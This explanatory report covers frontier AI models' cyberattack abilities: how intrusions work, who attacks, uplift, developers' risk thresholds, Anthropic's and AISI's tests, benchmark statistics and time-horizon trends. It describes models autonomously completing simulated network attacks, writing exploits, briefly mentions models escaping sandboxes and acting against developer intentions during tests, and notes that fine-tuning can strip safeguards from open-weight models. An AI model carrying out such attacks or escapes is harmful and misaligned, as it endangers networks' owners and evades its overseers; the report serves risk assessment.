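# Frontier AI models that can support cyberattacks, and the risk when criminals and states can use them

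## Cyberattacks, attackers and what an AI model adds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability of its time, the kind that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell for writing, research and programming. Since 2025 these models have become able to find security flaws in software and to carry out long parts of a network attack with little human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced Claude Mythos Preview, traced that model's strength in attack to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a developer doesn't have to build a special hacking model to get this ability. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, while criminals and governments can use it to break in. How much it helps attackers depends on how attacks work, who carries them out, and which parts of an attack were hard without it.

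### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network. It takes a series of steps, and failure at any one can end it. Security specialists call the series a kill chain, a military term that the arms maker Lockheed Martin brought into computing. Published versions differ in how many steps they list, but most can be summarised as choosing a target, getting in, spreading, and then taking data or causing damage.

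Attackers choose a target mostly by reading about what software an organisation runs, who works there and which of its machines can be reached from the internet. This requires time more than skill, and the time it takes limits how many organisations a small group can study.

Attackers often need no great technical skill to get in. They can use a stolen password, or an email that persuades an employee to give one up. They can also use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. To do so they need an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw. The most valuable vulnerabilities are zero-days, which have no fix because the software's maker does not yet know about them. Brokers have offered more than a million dollars for a single exploit against a phone. Anthropic observed that many flaws go unnoticed for years because only a few experts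 had the skill to find and exploit them.

Many attackers never need a zero-day. Once a maker publishes a fix, each machine stays vulnerable until somebody installs it, and many people take months. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of export controls on AI, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. A model that finds zero-days therefore removes an obstacle that many criminals could already avoid.

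Spreading through a network is harder to do cheaply. The first machine attackers reach is rarely the one they want, so they have to move from, say, a receptionist's laptop to the servers that hold records and backups, while working out an unfamiliar network and trying not to set off alarms. This used to take a skilled operator making many successive judgements, and an operator can attend to only a few networks at a time.

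The last stage of an attack depends on the attacker's aim. Copying files is easy, but finding the twenty that matter among several million, perhaps in a foreign language, takes a lot of work. Criminals who want to lock a victim's files can rent the software to do it. Damaging physical equipment is harder because few people understand both operational technology (the computers that monitor and control machinery) and the industrial process behind it.

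The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers to look for the bottlenecks in this chain. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says they can lie at any stage. Help with a step that is not a bottleneck adds little. For example, a gang that already gets into networks easily but cannot spread inside them gains almost nothing from better phishing emails.

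### Who attacks

A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or prepares cyberattacks. State-sponsored actors work for a government or under its direction. They aim to steal secrets, sabotage systems, or gain access they can use in a future conflict. They have salaried staff, can develop or buy their own exploits, and can wait. NotPetya is the familiar example of a state-sponsored attack, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests it as one precedent for thinking about worst cases. In June 2017, destructive software spread through an update to a Ukrainian tax program, then far beyond Ukraine, and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. The attackers had been tampering with the program's updates since at least April. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and the White House put the damage at more than ten billion dollars.

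Criminal attackers want money, and most have little reason to persist with a difficult victim when they can move on to another. In May 2021 DarkSide, a ransomware group, attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company paid about 4.4 million dollars and shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution, which left drivers queuing for petrol. DarkSide then announced that it had wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society, which is probably true.

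Hybrid actors mix state, criminal or political roles. The group researchers call APT41 spied on targets of interest to the Chinese government and also stole virtual currency from video-game companies for its members' profit. In 2020 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese nationals over intrusions at more than a hundred companies and organisations. A group like this can use the skills of a state programme in an ordinary theft, and investigators who see only the theft may misjudge who is behind it.

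The differences between attackers matter because those who gain most from a model may not be those who can do the most harm with it. Developers' risk policies focus on low-skilled attackers, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and generally set no threshold for how much a model adds to the abilities of a highly skilled, well-funded group. Such groups may gain less from a model immediately, since they can already do much of what it offers, but they are already so capable that a small addition could be very dangerous. The Forum leaves open how to compare a slight improvement in thousands of novices with a large one in a single capable actor.

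### Advice and action

Woodward and Rogoyski write that until 2025, documented malicious use of language models was mostly assistance with tasks such as making scam emails more convincing, writing malicious software faster, translating and researching targets. A chatbot can offer this kind of help, but it only answers questions in text. A person then has to understand the answer, carry it out, notice if it has failed and ask a better question. The person's own skill therefore remains a limit, and a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a confident wrong one soon gets stuck.

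An agent is a model set up to act in many steps with software tools. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose what to do next. This can go on for hours. Software called the scaffold, or harness, gives the model tools, a memory and a way to divide work. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, Frontier Model Forum executive director Chris Meserole (2026) divided an agent into four layers: the model, the harness, the environment in which the agent runs and the outside tools it can use. Anyone with access to a model can change the other layers without changing the model.

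A test result depends on both the model and its scaffold. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that earlier Claude models had struggled to play *Pokémon FireRed* even with a scaffold that gave them extra help, while Fable 5 finished the game using only raw screenshots. A stronger model can therefore manage with a simpler scaffold. But a good scaffold may also help a strong model more than a weak one. When Anthropic let its models keep notes in files while playing another game, *Slay the Spire*, the notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as they improved those of Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A model that fails to complete an attack in a test may therefore still complete it when somebody else uses a better scaffold.

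Attacks that run without an operator are much older than AI. In 1988 the Morris Worm, written by a graduate student, copied itself from machine to machine and reached perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. But it could try only the few methods its author had given it, so a machine that was closed to those methods was safe from it. An AI agent can respond to what it finds. The Frontier Model Forum treats full automation as a separate threshold because an attacker whose system can plan, adapt, work around the clock and attack many targets at once is no longer limited by a shortage of human operators.

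### Uplift, access and harm

Uplift is the difference that access to a model makes to what an attacker can do. Its three dimensions are speed, scale and depth. Suppose a gang of three needs two weeks to get from a stolen password to a company's backups. If a model cuts that to two days, the gang has gained speed, which matters most when defenders are racing to install a fix. If the gang can now work on forty companies at once, it has gained scale. If it gets into a well-defended bank that it had given up on, it has gained depth, meaning that it can complete an operation it couldn't before.

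People worry most about depth, but scale could do a lot of damage by itself, even if no attacker becomes more skilled. Small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government often have weak defences, and Meserole suggests that many of them escaped skilled attackers in the past only because they were not worth the effort. Automation reduces the effort needed to attack them.

The definition requires a comparison because an attacker who used a model might have done as well with ordinary tools. Anthropic's account of uplift includes this comparison, covering help towards serious harm that an attacker could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Amazon's threshold is "material uplift" beyond what public research and tools provide to a moderately skilled person, roughly someone with an undergraduate's understanding of attack methods. Other companies use the words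 "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement in interpreting such words, so two companies could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Uplift also depends on access, and neither ability nor access means that harm will occur. Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the software that a hospital's staff use to log in from home. If the developer has given the model only to twenty security firms, a ransomware gang gains nothing from that ability. If the gang then steals a login from one of the firms, it has access to the model, but it can't use the flaw against the hospital, which installed a fix the week before. A month later, another gang shuts the hospital down without AI, using a password that a nurse had reused. Evidence of ability, access or harm is therefore not enough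 to establish the other two.

Anthropic's recent models illustrate the difference between what a model can do and who can use it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When Fable 5's safeguards (measures that stop or detect harmful use) flag a request about cybersecurity, a weaker model answers it, whereas approved defenders get Mythos 5 without that barrier. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either one. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. It later restored them, and the underlying model's capabilities had not changed.

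### The models and the evidence

For the same reason, a model's launch date is a poor guide to who has access to it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 for paying customers on 23 April 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 with advanced math, coding capabilities* (2026), and outside developers could build on it by 25 April, according to The Decoder (2026). Its successor took longer to reach the public. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the US government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and general release came thirteen days later, according to Notebookcheck (2026). GPT-6 Astra also went to selected organisations first, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was keeping its most advanced cyber abilities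 for certain partners.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan for general release, though it extended its Project Glasswing partnership to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By November it was offering a newer model to all users with safeguards on (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Google was competing by then with Gemini 4, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes scores for its Carbon version among those of rival models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters, and the developer cannot take them back.

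| Model | Developer | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations; about 150 more from June | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April | Paying ChatGPT users; developers by 25 April | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June (preview); 9 July (general) | Trusted partners, then paying users and developers | Notebookcheck |
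| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | Anyone, once the weights were out (scheduled by 27 July) | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Selected organisations, then paying users and developers; fullest cyber abilities for certain partners | Axios |
| Gemini 4 | Google | By November | — | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | All users, with cyber safeguards | Anthropic |
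| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Paying and education users; developers | Rojas |

There are several kinds of evidence about what such models do for attackers, and all have gaps. Developers know their models best, but they choose which tests to publish and have a product to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements of dangerous ability also serve as publicity. Independent testers have less of a stake in the results. However, they mostly use simulated networks, often with safeguards switched off, so they measure the most a model can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets. Trials in which people attempt tasks with and without a model come closest to measuring uplift, though the volunteers are not criminals, and the risk models that extend such results rely heavily on expert guesses. Case reports describe real attacks, but they can cover only what somebody noticed,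 and they often come from the companies whose models the attackers used. Large datasets of incidents and vulnerabilities cover far more events but seldom record whether AI was involved. Government agencies may know more than any of these sources, but outsiders usually cannot check the intelligence behind an official warning.

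## What developers report about their own models

The first public account of a new model's cyber abilities nearly always comes from the company that built it, usually in a system card, a report that explains how the developer tested the model and why it released it. The system card is based on a written risk policy. In principle, the policy sets a threshold, which is an ability that would be too dangerous to release without further precautions. The developer tests whether a model has reached the threshold and, if it has, responds by, for example, strengthening safeguards, limiting who can use the model or not releasing it.

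It is hard to tell from test results whether a model has reached the threshold. Developers cannot test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so they use puzzles, old vulnerabilities and simulated networks. Low scores are fairly good evidence of safety, since a model that fails beginners' exercises is unlikely to break into a bank. High scores are harder to interpret. A model may solve every exercise and still fail against a defended network, so people at the company have to judge how much the scores mean.

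### Where the thresholds lie

OpenAI defined two levels of cyber capability in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind defined one in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) gives Amazon's threshold. Reflection AI, an American company, explains its threshold in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied its first open-weight model.

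| Developer | Level | A model reaches it if it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target |
| OpenAI | Critical | finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
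| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | Critical | enables a non-expert to find and exploit high-value vulnerabilities beyond what public tools and research allow |
| Reflection AI | Critical | contributes decisively to a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or to a broad advantage for attackers, in a way that models already available could not |

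Amazon defines its threshold by what a model lets a non-expert do, OpenAI mostly by what the model can do by itself, and Google DeepMind by the resulting harm. A model that let experienced government hackers work five times as fast but was of little use to anyone else would not cross Amazon's threshold, because non-experts would gain little. It could well reach OpenAI's High level, since it would remove a bottleneck, and it would reach Google DeepMind's level if the extra attacks did enough damage.

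The wording can also change within one document. Krishna and colleagues define Amazon's threshold as help to a non-expert, but conclude that the model gives no material help to "moderately skilled actors". The difference matters because a moderately skilled attacker needs less help than a non-expert to become dangerous.

Reflection AI's standard is relative to what other companies have already released. This is reasonable for a single model, since an attacker gains little from a second model with an ability that is already free to download. But each release also raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small steps could add up to a large increase in ability without any release being rated Critical.

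Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cyber abilities, and a footnote in the model's *System Card* (2026) states that the company's scaling policy did not require this. The card assesses the risks that the policy covers: chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research. It concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July keeps the thresholds for these risks, but Anthropic admits in it that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed one.

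Acting outside the policy has some merit, since a company that waited for its rules to mention a danger might have released Mythos Preview to everybody. However, a company can also reverse such a decision without breaking its rules, and outsiders can't tell what result would have changed the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains more broadly that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then relies on "vibes". He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but wants to know what higher score on the biology tests would have triggered the threshold. OpenAI also relied on judgement in February 2026, when it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without conclusive evidence that the model could automate an attack from beginning to end.

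### How Mythos Preview scored

Anthropic began with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text. It tested Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of 40, and the model solved every challenge every time. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer learn much about leading models from Cybench. In CyberGym, a harder test, a model receives a rough description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of the test's 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

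The improvement was much larger in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and the model produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. Exploit development also worried Anthropic more than discovery did, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call it one of the main reasons for the restricted launch in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

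Anthropic explains in the system card that almost all of Mythos Preview's 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had already fixed. The test also left out some of the browser's layers of defence, so an attacker would have needed more than these exploits to take over an ordinary user's computer. When Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Altogether, it could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only unreliably.

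Carlini and colleagues also ran their models against about a thousand open-source projects. They graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale from one (a simple crash) to five (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level three once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate, fully patched targets.

Outside testers ran an early version of the model in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks safely. It completed an attack on a simulated corporate network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. No other frontier model had done this. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security from start to finish without help. But the ranges lacked many of the defences that real companies use.

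The early version failed in a range that imitated operational technology. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a closed environment that keeps a model from reaching other systems. Anthropic described the results as a minimum because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested the version that Anthropic's partners received, and it completed AISI's own industrial range in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

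### The vulnerabilities Anthropic announced

A model can do well on known flaws because the answers were in its training data. To rule this out, Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search real software for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. After several weeks, they reported thousands of vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. They said the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a heavily tested video program, for 16 years, though they thought it would be hard to turn into an attack.

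The severity figures are partly an extrapolation. The model graded its own findings, and by April human experts had checked 198 of its reports. The experts gave the same grade in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining grades were equally accurate, the total would include more than a thousand critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample, and the model's grades may be less reliable for the other findings.

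Outsiders could check very little of this at the time. Software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic kept the details of the rest secret to avoid helping attackers. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unreleased documents. A fingerprint reveals nothing about a document's contents but matches only that document, so anyone who later sees the document can confirm that Anthropic had it in April. The fingerprints are a good safeguard against inventing results afterwards, but they can't show how serious a flaw is. Anthropic promised to publish the documents within 135 days of notifying the makers.

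About a thousand runs on OpenBSD produced several dozen findings and cost less than $20,000. The cost may matter as much as the number of findings, because a criminal gang could afford it.

Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is the kind of help to non-experts that Amazon's threshold describes. But people who work at an AI company are not typical novices, and we can't tell from the anecdote how often the same request failed.

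### Later models and OpenAI's tests

Mythos 5, the first successor to Mythos Preview, brought a smaller improvement. The security-testing company Irregular runs a benchmark called CyScenarioBench, in which a model must complete a long, multi-stage attack and gets no credit for partial success. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the tasks, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%, according to Epoch AI. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different laboratories' results on this test are comparable, which is unusual. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero, but Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so its score doesn't show how well Gemini 4 would do.

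In September 2026 Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.1 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests and was far ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all those it reported. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Anthropic said the new model was better at finding vulnerabilities and escaped from sandboxes less often in controlled tests. Anthropic again built the public version, Fable 5.2, on the same model, so Mythos 5.2's results also indicate what a Fable user might be able to do if the safeguards failed.

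OpenAI runs a model through each of its fifteen internal cyber ranges sixteen times and counts a range as passed if at least one attempt succeeds, whereas Anthropic's CyberGym score allows one attempt per task. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score about 20% under the single-attempt rule, but it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen. The sixteen-attempt figure is more useful for assessing an attacker who can retry freely, such as someone searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws, than for assessing one inside a bank's network, who may lose access after the first mistake.

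Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index to compare models despite such differences. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of one to five months. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a range of three to thirteen. OpenAI still sold GPT-5.5 to paying customers, and did not hold back its most advanced cyber abilities until GPT-6 Astra.

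### Assessing weaker models

Developers spend less effort on models they do not expect to be dangerous. Anthropic reported four cyber tests in depth for Claude Sonnet 5 and judged it much less capable than Mythos 5. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two models that are more capable than Sonnet 5 but also well below Mythos 5. Anthropic relied mainly on these comparisons with earlier models.

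Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite had more security knowledge than practical skill. Krishna and colleagues found that it answered more than 85% of questions correctly on general knowledge tests about security. On Cybench, it improved on an earlier Nova model by 7.5%, mostly on the easier challenges. It could often recognise a flaw but not exploit it. Amazon's expert testers then tried it on realistic practice networks, first working alone, then with extra information and finally with a person guiding it. They concluded that it remained below the critical threshold.

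The weakness of this assessment is that the testers were experts, while the threshold concerns non-experts. Tests by experts may show the most that a model can do, but they don't measure how much it helps a beginner. Amazon commissioned a study with nearly 800 participants for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the cyber assessment relied on benchmarks and expert testers.

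Reflection AI gave Beam 50 private challenges from Irregular, including ten from CyScenarioBench, and let it issue up to 1,000 commands on each. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert one. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Reflection AI rated Beam's cyber risk as Limited, the lower of the two ratings in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, because it was in line with comparable open-weight models. The company says Beam handles routine attacks reliably, but this somewhat overstates its results, since it failed five of the easy challenges and most of the other models solved nearly all of them.

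Reflection AI did not tune its scaffold for cybersecurity and acknowledges that a better one could raise Beam's score considerably. This matters more for an open-weight model, because an attacker can also train the model further. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests about cyberattacks, but a capable attacker with the model's parameters could remove much of this safeguard through further training. The company also removed material on practical attacks from the training data, which is probably harder to undo.

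### How far to trust the developers

Developers have far more access to their own models than anyone else does. They can test unfinished versions and versions without safeguards, and Anthropic could spend weeks searching software for vulnerabilities with a model that few outsiders had used. Anthropic also published failures, such as the cyber range that Mythos Preview could not complete, which makes its system card more useful than a list of successes.

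But developers choose the tests, and Luca Compagna (2026) of Endor Labs, a security company, argues that Anthropic's main cyber tests mostly measure attack. When Compagna gave Claude Fable 5 two hundred vulnerability repair tasks, 59.8% of its solutions worked but only 19.0% passed the security tests, which put it in the middle of Endor Labs' ranking. Endor Labs has its own products to sell, and Fable 5's safeguards pass some security requests to a weaker model, which may have lowered the score. Still, the result is awkward for Anthropic because Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, and that depends on the models being good at repairs.

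Benchmarks also become less useful when models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI found that many of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had reached this point, so they did not show a real difference between the two models. Anthropic responded by having its models search for unknown flaws in real software. These searches are more realistic tests, but outsiders cannot repeat them without access to the model, and cannot check the findings until the software's makers have fixed the flaws.

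Commercial interest can favor a finding of either low or high risk. Amazon and Reflection AI wanted to release their models, and a finding of low risk allowed them to. For a company with a restricted model, a finding of high risk can help advertise it. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the "strongest overall cyber capabilities" of any model it had released, a warning that would also interest a security firm looking for a product. The same document also included a less flattering finding. Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from models acting against their developers' intentions from very low to low, partly because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

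Critics such as Woodward and Rogoyski, who doubt announcements of dangerous ability, suspect that marketing explains more than this. The developer who writes the blog *I've done some things* suspects in *Will It Mythos?* (2026) that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was too expensive to offer widely while the company was short of computing capacity. The developer collected nine of the flaws that Mythos had found and reported that several other models could identify each one when told where to look and what to look for. The start-up AISLE has made a similar claim about small open models. Recognising a flaw with that help is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so these results do not show that the other models could have found the flaws themselves. The developer may be right about cost, but the model could still be dangerous.

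Outside tests support the central claim about attack ability. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported "a step up over previous frontier models". Epoch AI examined whether the claims were hype and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits and much better at it than GPT-5.5. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal because, Epoch AI explained, several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

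The evidence that Mythos Preview is much better at finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Organisations found many more vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave them the model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using it, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run several AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than those tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves defenders a lot of checking. Attackers would also have less checking to do.

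## Independent tests of attack capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell models, tests them before and after release and measures their cyber ability in two ways. It gives them short tasks that each test one skill, and it puts them in cyber ranges, where they have to carry out a whole attack. AISI has many short tasks, so these are better for tracking progress. It has only a few ranges, but attacking one is much more like a real intrusion.

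### Short tasks and time horizons

In a short task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI has 96 of these tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of them, sorted by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks.

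GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. In a comparison that the blog monkfrom.earth reproduces, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. The margins of error were plus or minus eight to ten points, so GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview could easily be chance, though its lead over GPT-5.4 probably isn't.

Percentages like these depend on which tasks the testers happened to include. A time horizon is easier to interpret because it is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The calculation starts with an estimate of how long each task would take a human expert. The testers then run the model on every task and look at how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR, a research non-profit that introduced the measure for software engineering, fits an S-shaped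 curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, a reflects the model's general ability, and b is how sharply its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which p equals 0.8, so log₂ t = (a − ln 4) / b. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If b is 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of only about 24 minutes.

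AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% standard and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. To track progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date, which gives a doubling time. In November 2025 it estimated that the doubling time was 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024.

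A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. This is about 2.8-fold for a doubling time of eight months and about 5.9-fold for 4.7 months. After two years, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about two hours at the slower rate and to more than nine hours at the faster one.

The February estimate is based on a small number of models, but no single model determines it. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or roughly 7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year. METR's separate tests on software tasks give some support to the estimate, as their results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over about the same period.

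Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them. To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks that it sometimes fails, and AISI had almost none left.

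AISI could calculate these horizons only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for the calculation to work. The published horizons are therefore lower than an attacker could get from the same models with a larger token budget.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and few experts had attempted the six longest. If all the times were twice their true length, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would be the same. An error only in the long tasks would distort the trend because it would affect recent models more than older ones.

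### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Models improved at multi-step cyberattacks well before any could complete one from start to finish. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the seven, completed 9.8. The best single run, which had a higher token limit, completed 22 steps.

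Step counts can make a model look closer to finishing than it is. AISI estimated at the time that an expert would need 14 hours for the whole range and about six hours for the 22 steps the model completed. The run therefore covered more than two-thirds of the steps but less than half of the work.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. A criminal who is stuck can therefore pay for a longer attempt without needing any extra skill. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

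Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* described this as a sign that defenders' head start was disappearing. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to eighteen months to catch up. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. AISI's post on the newer version gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, rather than 2.

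### What ten runs can establish

These results are less precise than they look, because ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the obvious estimate of its success rate is 30%, but a model with a true rate of either 15% or 50% would get exactly that result about one time in eight.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The table gives these intervals for The Last Ones, assuming the attempts are independent.

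| Model | Attempts that completed the range | 95% confidence interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the early one, but this doesn't establish that it was better. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Even the larger gap between the later version's 6 successes in 10 runs and GPT-5.5's first result of 2 in 10 would occur by chance 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42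 runs of each model.

The results also do not establish that GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview. The scores of 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 are close, but the intervals are so wide that either model could have been far better than the other. Both results are compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

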